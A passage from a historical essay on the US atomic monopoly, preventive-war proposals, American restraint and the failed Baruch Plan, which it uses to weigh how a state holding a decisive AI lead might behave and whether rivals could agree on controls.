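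These estimates were optimistic in one respect, because the committee had instructions to assume that every bomb reached its target. Even so, Harmon's officers thought that bombing early in a war would have "transcending" advantages, and they wanted as many bombs as possible ready for delivery. The Joint Chiefs, the heads of the armed services, broadly agreed with the report, though they treated its psychological conclusions as informed opinion on a question nobody could firmly settle.

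By 1955, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, planners expected an American atomic campaign to kill 60 million people and destroy 118 of 134 major Soviet cities. But by then the Soviet Union could retaliate with its own atomic bombs. The United States had held its monopoly only while its arsenal was too weak to destroy the Soviet Union.

### The people who wanted to use it

Some serious people wanted to exploit the monopoly while it lasted. They considered *preventive war*, which means attacking a rival to stop it from becoming strong later, even though the rival is not expected to attack.

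In a January 1946 memorandum on the future of the army, General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that if the United States were "truly realistic instead of idealistic", it would not allow any foreign power to have atomic weapons unless that power was a firm ally that Americans trusted completely. If another country started making them, a realistic United States would destroy its capacity to do so before it became dangerous. Groves added that America appeared to be idealistic.

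The British philosopher Bertrand Russell had gone to prison for opposing the First World War. Between 1945 and 1948 he argued several times that the Western powers should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. He expected Soviet leaders to give way. If they didn't, he thought a war fought before they had the bomb would be less terrible than one fought afterwards. Russell later denied having held this view, then admitted it in a 1959 television interview.

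Winston Churchill, then leader of the British opposition, told the American ambassador in April 1948 that the time had come to order the Soviets out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to destroy their cities if they refused. That October he made a softer version of the argument in public, saying that the West was more likely to get a lasting settlement without bloodshed if it set out its demands before the Soviet Union also had atomic bombs.

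The idea also had supporters inside the American government. After the atomic tests at Bikini in 1946, the government asked a board under Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assess the results. According to Gentile, the board's final report warned that a surprise attack with atomic, biological and chemical weapons could depopulate vast areas. The board therefore wanted the country to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression" so that American forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider the change and bracketed the relevant paragraphs for him. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, explained in a covering letter that Congress would have to redefine aggression and give the president a duty to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent an attack. Gentile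 notes that "retaliation" was an odd word for a strike that would come first.

General Orvil Anderson had reasoned the same way in a report he helped write on the American bombing of Japan. It argued that an enemy that builds a force meant to eventually destroy you has already committed an act of war, so destroying that force is defence. Anyone who accepts this can launch a preventive war and still believe that democracies fight only in self-defence. In a classified memorandum, Admiral Ralph Ofstie recommended a preventive war with heavy use of nuclear weapons. But in October 1949, when the navy was fighting the air force over money for bombers, he told Congress that bombing cities was morally wrong.

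The most public calls came in the summer of 1950, a year after the Soviet test and weeks after the Korean War began. Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in Boston that the United States should be willing to pay "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". He suggested that Americans would earn a proud title as the first "aggressors for peace". Days later Anderson, by then head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to.

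These men wanted to prevent an atomic war that they thought the Soviet Union would otherwise start, and Russell also wanted world government. None of them proposed to attack for loot or territory, so the restraint claim, which rules out only attacks and coercion for gain, doesn't quite cover the danger they represented. A state can do enormous harm while believing that it is protecting everyone. Its officials will find it hard to argue against an attack once they have accepted that the target's weapons factories are already an act of war, and American officials could make the same claim about a Chinese data centre.

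### How the government answered

Truman and his senior advisers never adopted preventive war. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the air force chief of staff, removed Anderson from his post. The White House disowned Matthews's speech, and the following year Truman sent him to Ireland as ambassador. In a broadcast on 1 September 1950, the president called preventive war a weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries. Time wrote in *Background For War* that he had "effectively, and prudently" quietened official discussion, though ordinary Americans went on talking about it.

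Truman was blunter in his memoirs. He thought it foolish to believe that war could stop war, and wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile is wary of such recollections because he thinks Truman and others later described the 1940s as years of deterrence, although planners at the time were mostly working out how to win a war. In Gentile's account, preventive war never became policy because nobody could say exactly when it would be justified and because Americans held to the ideal of not striking first.

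The fullest official answer is in NSC-68, a secret paper on Soviet strategy that Paul Nitze, a State Department official, wrote for Truman in April 1950. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* calls it perhaps the major milestone in postwar American defence planning. Nitze wanted a huge military build-up, and he considered a deliberate war against the Soviet Union as one option.

Nitze gave two sets of reasons against it. The first was practical and close to Harmon's. An atomic attack would be a powerful blow, but the Soviet leaders probably wouldn't give in, and their armies could still take most of Europe and Asia. The second was moral and political. A surprise attack would repel many Americans, even if they rallied behind the war once it had started, and responsibility for it would be "morally corrosive". Still more people in other countries would doubt that the war was just,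 so the victor would struggle to build a decent international order. He did allow the United States to strike first if a Soviet attack was already on its way or about to come.

Nitze's moral and practical reasons both counted against an attack, so he never had to say which he would follow if they conflicted. If the air force had shown him a plan to destroy every Soviet bomb and army unit in a week, his practical objection would have disappeared. The moral objection might have been enough to stop the attack, but his paper does not show whether it would have been.

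### Trying to use the bomb as a threat

A country can exploit a weapon without firing it. The United States tried this to a limited extent during its atomic monopoly, never very openly, and historians can trace few gains to the bomb.

In September 1945, James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, jokingly asked whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and then conceded nothing. Joseph Stalin seems to have decided that the best response to atomic pressure was to show that it didn't work. The meeting ended without agreement, three weeks before the "sacred trust" speech.

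The next dispute was over Iran, where Soviet troops had occupied the north during the war and stayed past the agreed withdrawal date of 2 March 1946. The United States protested and supported Iran at the new United Nations Security Council, and the troops had left by May. In 1952 Truman told reporters that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum. His staff then had to explain that he was using the word loosely, and historians have never found such a message. In later retellings the ultimatum became an explicit atomic threat. A more ordinary explanation for the withdrawal is that Iran's prime minister had promised the Soviets an oil concession in return for leaving. The Iranian parliament refused to approve the concession in 1947.

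The clearest American atomic signal came during the Berlin blockade. In June 1948 the Soviets cut the roads and railways to the western half of the city, and in July the United States sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain. The same type of plane had bombed Hiroshima, and newspapers called these atomic bombers, but none of them could carry an atomic bomb. The Soviets kept up the blockade for another ten months, ending it only after Western aircraft had fed the city through a winter. The bombers may have discouraged them from shooting at the airlift, but Stalin probably didn't want a war in any case.

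It's unclear whether these episodes count for or against American restraint. The United States wanted to benefit from the bomb, but it stopped well short of what Churchill advised, even though a threat would have required far less than an attack, including far fewer bombs. This was partly because the threat wasn't very believable. Hardly anyone would expect a country to destroy Moscow over an oil concession or a road to Berlin, and Soviet spies had passed on American production figures that let the Soviets work out that the stockpile was small.

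### Why the United States held back

A shortage of bombs explains much of the decision not to attack, at least until 1948. With nine bombs, or thirteen, the United States could have killed several hundred thousand people but couldn't have disarmed the Soviet Union, which covered a sixth of the world's land. This explanation gets weaker with each year. By 1949 the United States could carry out the Trojan war plan, so if it had only been waiting for enough bombs, we would expect it to have started seriously considering an attack that year.

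The Soviet army still stood in Germany, within reach of the Rhine. Bombing Soviet cities would have risked a Soviet occupation of Paris and Rome, and the American army, which had shrunk from more than eight million soldiers in 1945 to well under a million, couldn't have prevented it. Liberating the continent would have meant repeating the last war against a stronger enemy. Even a government that cared nothing for Russian lives would therefore have had good reason not to attack.

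American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. Groves told officials in 1945 that the Soviets might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb. In July 1949, weeks before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that mid-1953 was the most probable date. People who expect to keep an advantage for years have little reason to use it now. But General Albert Wedemeyer, the army's director of plans, was already warning in January 1947 that the Soviets would have atomic weapons within a few years and might use them in a surprise attack. Still, leaders had not agreed on a deadline that might have forced a decision.

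Truman gave moral reasons, some of them before he had any reason to improve his reputation. On 10 August 1945, the day after the Nagasaki bombing, he told his cabinet that he had ordered a halt to the atomic bombing because the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible and he didn't like killing "all those kids". In July 1948, during the Berlin crisis, he told officials that the bomb was used "to wipe out women and children and unarmed people" and that they had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Two months later, however, he assured Forrestal that he would order its use if he had to, though he prayed that he never would.

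Truman seems to have had a strong moral reluctance to use atomic weapons but no absolute rule against using them. His reluctance probably mattered most where the practical case for an attack was unclear. It's harder to say whether it would have outweighed a promising plan for victory, because nobody ever brought him one. It didn't stop him from ordering the bombing of Hiroshima when he thought that would end the war.

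Ordinary Americans gave Truman little reason to attack. Most wanted their soldiers home, and polls found that only a small minority wanted to start a war with the Soviet Union. But around 85 per cent had approved of the atomic bombing of Japan, so they objected more to starting a war than to using the bomb. If a president could have presented an attack as a response to Soviet aggression, most of them might have supported it, as Nitze expected.

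After the monopoly ended, the American arsenal grew from about 300 weapons in 1950 to more than 2,400 in 1955, by the Department of Energy's count, so a shortage of weapons no longer explains why the United States did not attack. In September 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that, if the arms race went on indefinitely, the country might have to ask whether its duty to future generations required starting a war at the best moment. By the end of 1954 his administration had rejected preventive war in its official security policy. This is better evidence of restraint than anything from 1946, because an American attack could by then have destroyed the Soviet Union. But the Soviet Union could by then have bombed London and Paris, and perhaps New York, so fear of retaliation may also explain the decision.

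### How much the restraint proves

The United States had several reasons not to attack, each sufficient on its own, so it is hard to judge its character from its restraint. If a man doesn't steal from an empty till, nobody learns whether he is honest. A calculation with invented numbers makes the point more precise.

Suppose 200 states each hold a monopoly on some weapon. Half are benign and half are opportunists, which attack or coerce others whenever they expect to gain. An observer who knows nothing else about one of these states should give a 50 per cent chance that it is benign. If a benign state holds back 99 per cent of the time, then 99 of the 100 benign states don't attack.

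How many opportunists hold back depends on the weapon. If it is weak, attacking is usually a bad idea even for an opportunist, so suppose that 80 of the 100 hold back. Of the 179 states that hold back, 99 are benign. When the observer learns that a particular state held back, the chance that it is benign is therefore 99/179, or about 55 per cent, which is five points higher than before its years of good behaviour.

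If the weapon is decisive, attacking pays and suppose only 30 of the 100 opportunists hold back. Now 99 of 129 restrained states are benign, which is about 77 per cent. In general, if *b* is the starting belief that the state is benign, *h* the chance that a benign state holds back and *o* the chance that an opportunist does, the new belief is

*bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*o*).

The behaviour is the same in both cases. Only *o* has changed, and *o* is a fact about the weapon and the circumstances.

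For the monopoly as a whole, the chance that an opportunistic state would have refrained from attacking seems closer to 80 per cent than to 30. Even 80 may be too low for the period until 1948, because it's hard to see what such a state could have gained with a dozen unassembled bombs. For 1949, a figure between the two might be reasonable. If the chance was 55 per cent, the probability that the state is benign rises from 50 per cent to about 64 per cent.

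Groves and Russell complicate the estimate of *h*, the probability that a benign state holds back from attacking. Neither wanted plunder, but both thought a well-meaning power should be ready to fight before its rival had the bomb. If benign states sometimes agree with them, *h* is lower than 99 per cent. If it is 80 per cent when the weapon is weak, both kinds of state are equally likely to hold back, so the observer learns nothing from restraint. One can reply that a state that launches preventive atomic wars shouldn't count as benign, which seems right to most people. But then anyone who calls the United States benign has to predict that it would reject the arguments of its own equivalents of Groves and Anderson, even with a much better weapon.

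Kagan's argument has some merit. Americans could have threatened far more than they did, and some countries in their place would have. What the United States did for others in those years is also evidence for his view, as is its 1946 offer of international control. But the fact that it didn't conquer the world is, on its own, only weak evidence of benevolence, and it tells us more about Truman's government than about any government that might hold a decisive AI advantage.

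### How an AI advantage would differ

The American advantage shrank each month as the Soviet Union came closer to building its own bomb, helped by spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked inside the American project. An AI lead might also leak away, as Aschenbrenner fears. But if Amodei is right that each generation of AI can help to build the next, the lead could grow instead. A leader whose advantage is growing feels less pressure to attack before it runs out, which is reassuring in the short run, but its rival has more reason to strike early. The leader must also hold back for much longer. Truman had to keep his promise for four years before the Soviet Union had a bomb that could begin to deter an American attack, but if an AI lead keeps growing, there is no date by which a rival can be expected to deter the leader.

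AI could also be used on a smaller scale than atomic bombs, and with far less bloodshed. Truman could do little except threaten a Soviet city, and for most purposes that threat was of little use. A country with superintelligence might shut down a rival's power grid for an hour, sabotage one laboratory, empty a ministry's bank accounts or make a candidate lose an election. It could match the pressure to the demand, so other governments would find its threats easier to believe. It might do some of this without anyone being able to prove who was responsible.

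The moral explanation for American restraint rests partly on Truman's revulsion at killing children. An official who proposes disabling an empty foreign data centre at night isn't asking a president to kill anyone. Some of what held Truman back would still apply, such as the belief that a democracy doesn't strike first. But the Compton board had already asked for a new definition of aggression in the 1940s, when striking first meant burning cities, and that request would be easier to grant if the strike killed no one.

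The third difference is that AI could provide an army. In every plan of the 1940s, bombers could destroy the Soviet Union's factories but couldn't occupy the country or keep its army out of France. If AI could run drones, robots and surveillance on the scale Aschenbrenner describes, the United States could hold territory without sending millions of conscripts and protect its allies from the kind of invasion Harmon's officers expected. With superintelligence, the two practical reasons that best explain American restraint in 1949 might both disappear.

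Unlike the Soviet Union for most of the 1940s, Russia and China can answer an attack with nuclear weapons. As long as AI can't reliably stop those weapons, the United States, whatever kind of government it has, will have a strong reason not to attack either country.

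## The Baruch Plan and why it failed

In June 1946, less than a year into its nuclear monopoly, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs. The Soviet Union did not accept the terms. The episode is the closest precedent for judging whether a dominant America would share its power and whether its rivals would believe its promises.

### Stimson's direct approach

In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to talk to the Soviets about the bomb before it was ready. He had little success, and his efforts made Roosevelt wonder whether he was a security risk. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, got a hearing more easily. A paper of his in the State Department's published records shows that in July 1945 he still wanted the Soviet Union to become freer at home before it got any part in atomic energy. By September he no longer held that view.

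*Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (Stimson, 1945), dated 11 September, advised the president to drop that condition because the Soviets would resent it too much. Stimson thought they would have a bomb in four to twenty years, and that the exact date mattered much less than whether they were willing partners by then. He wrote that "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him", and warned that if the United States kept negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", the Soviets would grow more suspicious and work harder to build their own.

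Stimson proposed that the United States consult Britain and then go straight to Moscow. The United States would stop making and improving atomic bombs if the Soviets and the British agreed to do the same. It would lock up the bombs it had if all three governments promised not to use one without the others' consent. They might also share what they learned about commercial and humanitarian uses. France and China could join later, and then the United Nations. Stimson cared most that the offer come from the United States, because he thought the Soviets wouldn't take a debate among many small countries seriously.

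Stimson admitted that the Soviets might cheat and get a bomb a little sooner, but he didn't explain how anyone would find out. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of what the 1940s can teach people who want to govern AI, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call his covenant ill thought-out because it had no safeguards or punishments. The proposal also confused the cabinet, which discussed it on 21 September. Some members thought Stimson wanted to give the Soviets the bomb, and Forrestal, then secretary of the navy, compared the idea to appeasing Hitler. Robert Patterson fully supported the proposal in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*.

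Truman adopted Stimson's aim but not his method. In November he and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada called for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The Soviets agreed in December, and the General Assembly set up the commission in January 1946. The Soviet Union could count on the vote of only one of the other eleven members, Poland. Stimson had warned against this kind of forum. Meanwhile, the United States kept making bombs.

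### Owning the uranium

To prepare a US proposal, the State Department formed a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official. The committee turned to a group of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, supplied many of the ideas. The Acheson–Lilienthal report came out in March 1946.

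The consultants started with the problem that power reactors also produce plutonium, and that a plant that enriches uranium for reactors can enrich it further for bombs. If governments ran these facilities and merely promised not to make bombs, inspectors would have to track every kilogram of material and guess at the governments' intentions. The consultants thought this would fail, partly because few good scientists would want to spend their careers as policemen.

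The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed that an international body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own all the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help make a bomb. Countries could still use radioactive materials in medicine and research, and run safer reactors, under licence. If an inspector found a government running an enrichment plant, that alone would show it had broken the agreement, whatever it said the plant was for.

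A government could still send soldiers to seize the Authority's plants on its own territory, but everyone would notice. It would then need about a year to convert the plants to making bombs, by the estimate the American delegate later gave, or less if it had prepared in secret. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that a seizure in one left the others with plants of their own. If the arrangement collapsed, the great powers would begin an arms race from roughly equal positions. The plan therefore relied on each power learning in time that another had stopped cooperating, rather than on indefinite trust.

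A weaker part of the plan was the consultants' hope that the Authority could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in other isotopes, so that the fuel still produced power but couldn't easily be used to make a bomb. They admitted that a capable country might reverse the process. According to a State Department press release, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), doubts spread so fast that within two weeks Groves had called together a group of scientists to consider them. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the idea was highly speculative and that later experience hasn't supported it.

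Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* accepts, in its chapter on the transition, that the US monopoly would disappear within five to twenty years anyway and that an agreement would speed this up. The Authority would have to begin with uranium, because it couldn't control anything else until it knew where the ore was. For some years the bombs and the plants that made them would stay in the United States, and if the plan broke down during that time, the consultants wrote, "we shall be in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". They left most of the timetable to negotiation. They thought the order of the steps might decide whether countries accepted the plan but would not affect how well it worked once running.

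That passage probably reassured American senators. But the State Department had published the report, so Soviet officials could read it too, and they had good reason to dislike a plan that the United States could abandon halfway and still be ahead.

### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Lilienthal wrote in his diary that the news made him feel sick. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report, as Zaidi and Dafoe put it, and spent the spring rewriting it with friends who knew little about atomic energy. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead". Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) has the text of his speech.

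Baruch kept the Authority but limited what it would own or manage to activities that might threaten world security. It would inspect and license the rest, which left more room for private mining companies. His larger change was to punishment, which he wanted to be "immediate, swift, and sure". The United Nations charter let any of the five great powers veto Security Council action against a violator, including itself, and Baruch wanted to stop countries from using the veto to protect themselves.

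Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, and the columnist Walter Lippmann argued publicly that the fight over the veto was pointless. If a great power seized the Authority's plants, they said, the only real punishment would be war, and other countries could go to war without a vote. Acheson later wrote that Baruch's language on punishment was almost certain to wreck any chance of Soviet acceptance. Zaidi and Dafoe think Baruch couldn't easily give way because he had so often told the public how much the veto mattered.

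The veto mattered more to the Soviets than the critics acknowledged. The United States nearly always had a majority on the Security Council, so without a veto the council could have given legal approval to an attack on the Soviet Union. Dmitri Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, thought that any international body controlling atomic energy would probably be American in practice.

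Baruch also fixed more of the timetable. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its knowledge only after the control system was in "effective operation" and the punishments were in place. He gave no dates and didn't say who would decide when the system was effective. The promise was subject to "our constitutional processes", which meant at least the Senate's consent. Congress was also about to pass the Atomic Energy Act, which restricted the sharing of atomic secrets even with Britain.

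Zaidi and Dafoe call the result a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States would give up little in the early stages and could leave without losing much after learning where the Soviets had uranium. The term describes the effect fairly, but Baruch wasn't solely responsible for it. The consultants had also put uranium first and assumed that the bombs would stay in America for some time. On paper, the survey treated everyone alike, because the Authority would map deposits in every country. But the United States had much less to lose from such a map, since it already had working bombs and had been secretly trying to buy up the world's best ore.

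### Gromyko's answer

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June. His proposed treaty, the United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946), was three pages long and reversed Baruch's order. Every country would promise at once not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy any it had within three months, though only the United States had any.

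Under Baruch's plan, an international body would own the dangerous plants, and inspectors would have free access to any country. Gromyko's proposal would have left the plants with national governments. According to a news report, Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, he proposed a Security Council committee to work out how to enforce the treaty, and said at a private meeting in July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection. He thought only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

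According to the National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, Gromyko asked each country to pass its own laws within six months, with severe penalties for violations. In July he said the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but the Soviet Union would keep its veto there. Baruch would release American knowledge in stages, while Gromyko wanted an organised exchange of scientific information from the start.

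Walter Bedell Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow, called this "thoroughly disingenuous" in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*. He thought Gromyko wanted to seize the moral lead and distract people from inspection. Smith suggested that the United States regain the lead by offering to discuss the control of all weapons. By late June both governments were already considering how their proposals would look to the public.

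The two plans put different countries at risk.

| Stage | Baruch's plan | Who is exposed | Gromyko's plan | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | The Authority surveys the world's uranium | The Soviet Union, which loses its secrecy while America keeps its bombs | All countries ban the bomb, and America destroys its stockpile | The United States, which loses its bombs while the Soviet programme stays hidden |
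| Middle | The Authority takes over mines and dangerous plants | Mainly the Soviet Union, because America can still quit and be ahead | Governments pass their own laws, and committees discuss control | The United States and its European allies, who face a larger Soviet army |
| Late | America stops making bombs and gives up its stockpile | Both sides, if either has hidden bombs or plants | A control system starts, subject to the veto | Any country that relies on it, because a great power can block enforcement |

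Each government was asking the other to give up its main protection. The American army had mostly gone home, so American leaders relied on the bomb to deter the Soviet army in Europe. The Soviets relied on secrecy, which made it very hard for American war planners to find targets in the Soviet Union. A reliable survey would have shown them what to bomb. Moscow had good reason to worry about this, given what Groves thought a realistic America would do to foreign atomic plants.

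### Bikini, the vote and the deadlock

On 1 July, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, an American bomber dropped an atomic bomb on a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The United States set off a second bomb there, under water, on 25 July. The two explosions used up two of the roughly nine bombs it had. The military had planned the tests months earlier, largely because the navy and the army's air force were arguing about whether ships could survive an atomic attack, and it invited Soviet observers. The timing was therefore probably careless rather than a threat. But *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, wrote that the explosion had destroyed belief in American talk of atomic disarmament. Stimson had wanted to offer to halt this kind of work, but Baruch's plan allowed it to continue until the last stage.

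*Pravda* also asked why the plan let the Americans make bombs for most of the transition. Wallace had made much the same objection in a July letter to Truman. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only "two cards" to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. The letter became public in September, and Truman dismissed Wallace soon afterwards, mainly over a speech criticising American policy towards the Soviets.

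Soviet diplomats then changed their approach. Skobel'tsyn complained in October that his side looked weak because it seemed to oppose any verification. Later that month Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Molotov still attacked Baruch's plan at the United Nations as a way to keep the American monopoly, and warned that other countries might answer atomic bombs with atomic bombs "and perhaps something else". But in November he asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed.

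Baruch didn't wait to find out what this meant. He wanted a vote before the end of the year, when three of the commission's members would give up their seats. On 30 December 1946 the commission approved a report containing his main proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council. Baruch resigned in January, and OSTI's *International control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, calls the plan a "dead letter" by early 1947.

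The talks dragged on, and in March 1947 the Security Council asked for a second report. In June the Soviets proposed regular inspections of declared plants, which governments would still own. This went further than Gromyko had gone a year earlier, but it would have done little to find undeclared plants, and most members rejected it. By 1948 the majority wanted to suspend the commission. United Nations records show that in the Security Council debate Dmitri Manuilsky, the Ukrainian delegate, called the suspension a design to wreck the General Assembly's resolutions on atomic disarmament.

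In late 1948 the United States and the Soviet Union were still arguing about the order of steps. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* summarises a November 1948 directive to Soviet diplomats, which called quotas on atomic production useless without a ban on the weapons. The Soviet test in August 1949 ended the US monopoly that the talks were about. The United Nations dissolved the commission in 1952.

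### Would Stalin have accepted any plan?

Many historians think no American offer could have worked. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables from Stalin's files, written in late 1946, in which Molotov and Stalin paid close attention to the wording of Soviet proposals. Holloway warns that this doesn't mean they wanted an agreement or thought one possible. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he also wanted to keep the Americans from benefiting politically from theirs. Criticising Baruch while offering a reasonable-sounding alternative served that purpose well. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making a bomb.

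The Soviet bomb programme supports the same conclusion. Skobel'tsyn had addressed his October letter to Lavrentii Beria as well as Molotov. Beria, who was responsible for the bomb project, didn't slow it down while the diplomats discussed control. The first Soviet reactor started up in Moscow on 25 December 1946, five days before the commission voted. Stalin also opposed letting in foreign inspectors, and the United States couldn't have trusted a plan without them.

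This is good evidence of Stalin's views in late 1946, after he had heard Baruch's terms and seen the Bikini tests, but weaker evidence of his views in September 1945. A government that starts a bomb programme may still be willing to trade it away, and the Americans also kept theirs running during the talks. In his full remark, Gromyko also said that Stalin understood perfectly well that Truman would not give up atomic weapons. If Gromyko was right, Stalin refused partly because he expected the United States to keep its bombs.

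It's still hard to find an offer that Stalin would have both accepted and kept. Stimson's version had no inspectors, which made it the easiest to sign but would also have made it the easiest to break. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that Stalin's successors might have been more accommodating if he had died in the autumn of 1945, but nothing in the cables suggests that Stalin himself would have been.

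### Did the Americans want a refusal?

Some historians put more blame on the Americans. Larry Gerber argued in a 1982 article that the plan was meant to protect American predominance. In *The Winning Weapon*, Gregg Herken described officials who expected their monopoly to last and to help them in disputes with Moscow. They therefore had little reason to offer much for an agreement. Shane Maddock goes further and suggests that Baruch deliberately designed the plan as obvious propaganda.

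Plenty of evidence indicates that the Americans wanted to keep their lead until the very end. In July 1946 Truman told Baruch that the country shouldn't "throw away our gun" until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch and his team supported only a deal that required no substantial compromises from the United States, and they abandoned international control once the Soviets refused that deal. Zaidi and Dafoe write that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. Baruch wanted to make sure that the Soviets were blamed for the failure.

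But wanting to keep the lead during the transition is different from wanting the Soviets to reject the plan. Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer seem to have believed in their plan, even though it already let the United States keep its bombs until late in the process. Zaidi and Dafoe offer several motives for Baruch's changes that don't imply he wanted the plan to fail. He wanted to be seen as its author, to protect the United States if the Soviets cheated, and to keep private companies in the nuclear industry. *The Baruch Plan*, a House Foreign Affairs Committee study from the early 1970s, describes the plan as "an early, serious attempt" at international control.

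The best evidence of American sincerity is the final stage of Baruch's timetable, which would have left no country with an atomic bomb, including the United States, if everyone had cooperated. Very few dominant states have ever put such an offer in writing. The main reason for doubt is that the United States risked little by making it. An opportunistic government could safely have proposed the same terms, because it would have expected either a refusal that made its rival look bad or a survey of Soviet uranium before it gave up a single bomb. So the offer is some evidence that the United States was benevolent, but a halt to bomb production in late 1945 would have been much stronger evidence.

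### The order of the steps

Even if both governments had wanted to be rid of the bomb, they could still have failed, because one of them had to go first. Baruch said that before a country gives up its winning weapons "it must have more than words to reassure it". He meant the United States, but Soviet leaders could have said the same about giving up their secrecy.

Invented numbers can illustrate how much trust the plan required. If a completed agreement was worth 10 to Moscow, and revealing its uranium before the Americans walked out meant a loss of 40, accepting was worthwhile only if 10*p* was greater than 40(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance that the Americans would carry out the whole plan. *p* therefore had to be above 80 per cent. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have needed similar confidence in Stalin. If the two sides could have divided the steps so that neither ever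 risked more than 10, a chance just above 50 per cent would have been enough.

They would have found it hard to divide the steps that way. Once foreign surveyors had found a Soviet uranium mine, the Soviets couldn't have made its location secret again. The Americans could have handed over their bombs a few at a time, but they refused to say how many they had, so the Soviets couldn't have been sure that the last one was gone. The stockpile was only nine bombs, so hiding three would have been a serious breach. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the wider difficulty as a conflict between transparency and security. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy the Americans would also have given them the locations of targets to bomb.

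This explanation fits the later record well. By 1947 the Soviets accepted some inspection in principle, and the Americans had always said they would eventually give up the bomb, yet the diplomats kept arguing about which would come first. It also doesn't require anyone to have acted in bad faith. But it can't explain everything, because neither government seriously pursued a compromise on the timetable, such as pausing bomb production during the first survey, and two governments that badly wanted an agreement would probably have tried one.

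Zaidi and Dafoe think that several causes were each enough to make the plan fail, and that better diplomacy alone would not have saved it. That would have taken a larger change, such as a Soviet Union that accepted second place, fewer quarrels over Europe and Asia, or two sides with roughly equal military strength. Their judgement seems right. The American terms probably didn't prevent a treaty, since Stalin would very likely have refused better ones, but they made it easier for him to refuse and gave him an honest argument for doing so.

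### From the bomb to AI

Aschenbrenner would ask more of China than Baruch asked of the Soviet Union, and would offer less in return. Baruch's plan ended with the United States giving up its atomic weapons, whereas under Aschenbrenner's the United States would keep superintelligence and its rivals would go without. The Soviets doubted that the last stage of Baruch's plan would ever come, and a Chinese leader would know that Aschenbrenner's has no stage at which the United States gives up its advantage.

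A defender can answer that the American lead in 1946 wasn't big enough. The Soviet Union could refuse because it had a huge army in Europe and a good chance of building its own bomb. If China had no hope of catching up, it might have to accept. The Baruch Plan's failure doesn't refute this, because nobody has made such an offer from an unbeatable position. But American officials overestimated their lead in 1946 too, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb only 32 months after the commission's vote. And a rival that accepts because it has no choice hasn't shown that it trusts the promise. China's leaders would have to trust it while they could still refuse, as Soviet leaders could in 1946.

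Verification would probably be harder as well. A country that wanted a bomb needed tonnes of uranium and factories the size of small towns. AI also needs large buildings full of chips, which an international body could in principle count or own. But once a model exists, a thief can copy it in far less than a year, with little of the warning that the Acheson–Lilienthal consultants relied on. Zaidi and Dafoe add that private companies, not governments, develop most AI, and that its dangers are harder to see than a ruined city. They also note that extra bombs add little once a country can retaliate after any attack, whereas AI has no obvious point where more stops being useful. Without such a point, neither side could easily decide it was safe enough to stop racing.

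Some differences make agreement easier. Zaidi and Dafoe thought in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than Truman and Stalin did, and had less sharply opposed interests. Relations between Washington and Beijing have been poor since then, but the two countries still trade far more than the United States and the Soviet Union ever did. Zaidi and Dafoe also stress that the 1940s are a single case, and one large accident could have changed the result. The plan's failure therefore doesn't show that rivals can never agree to control a dangerous technology.

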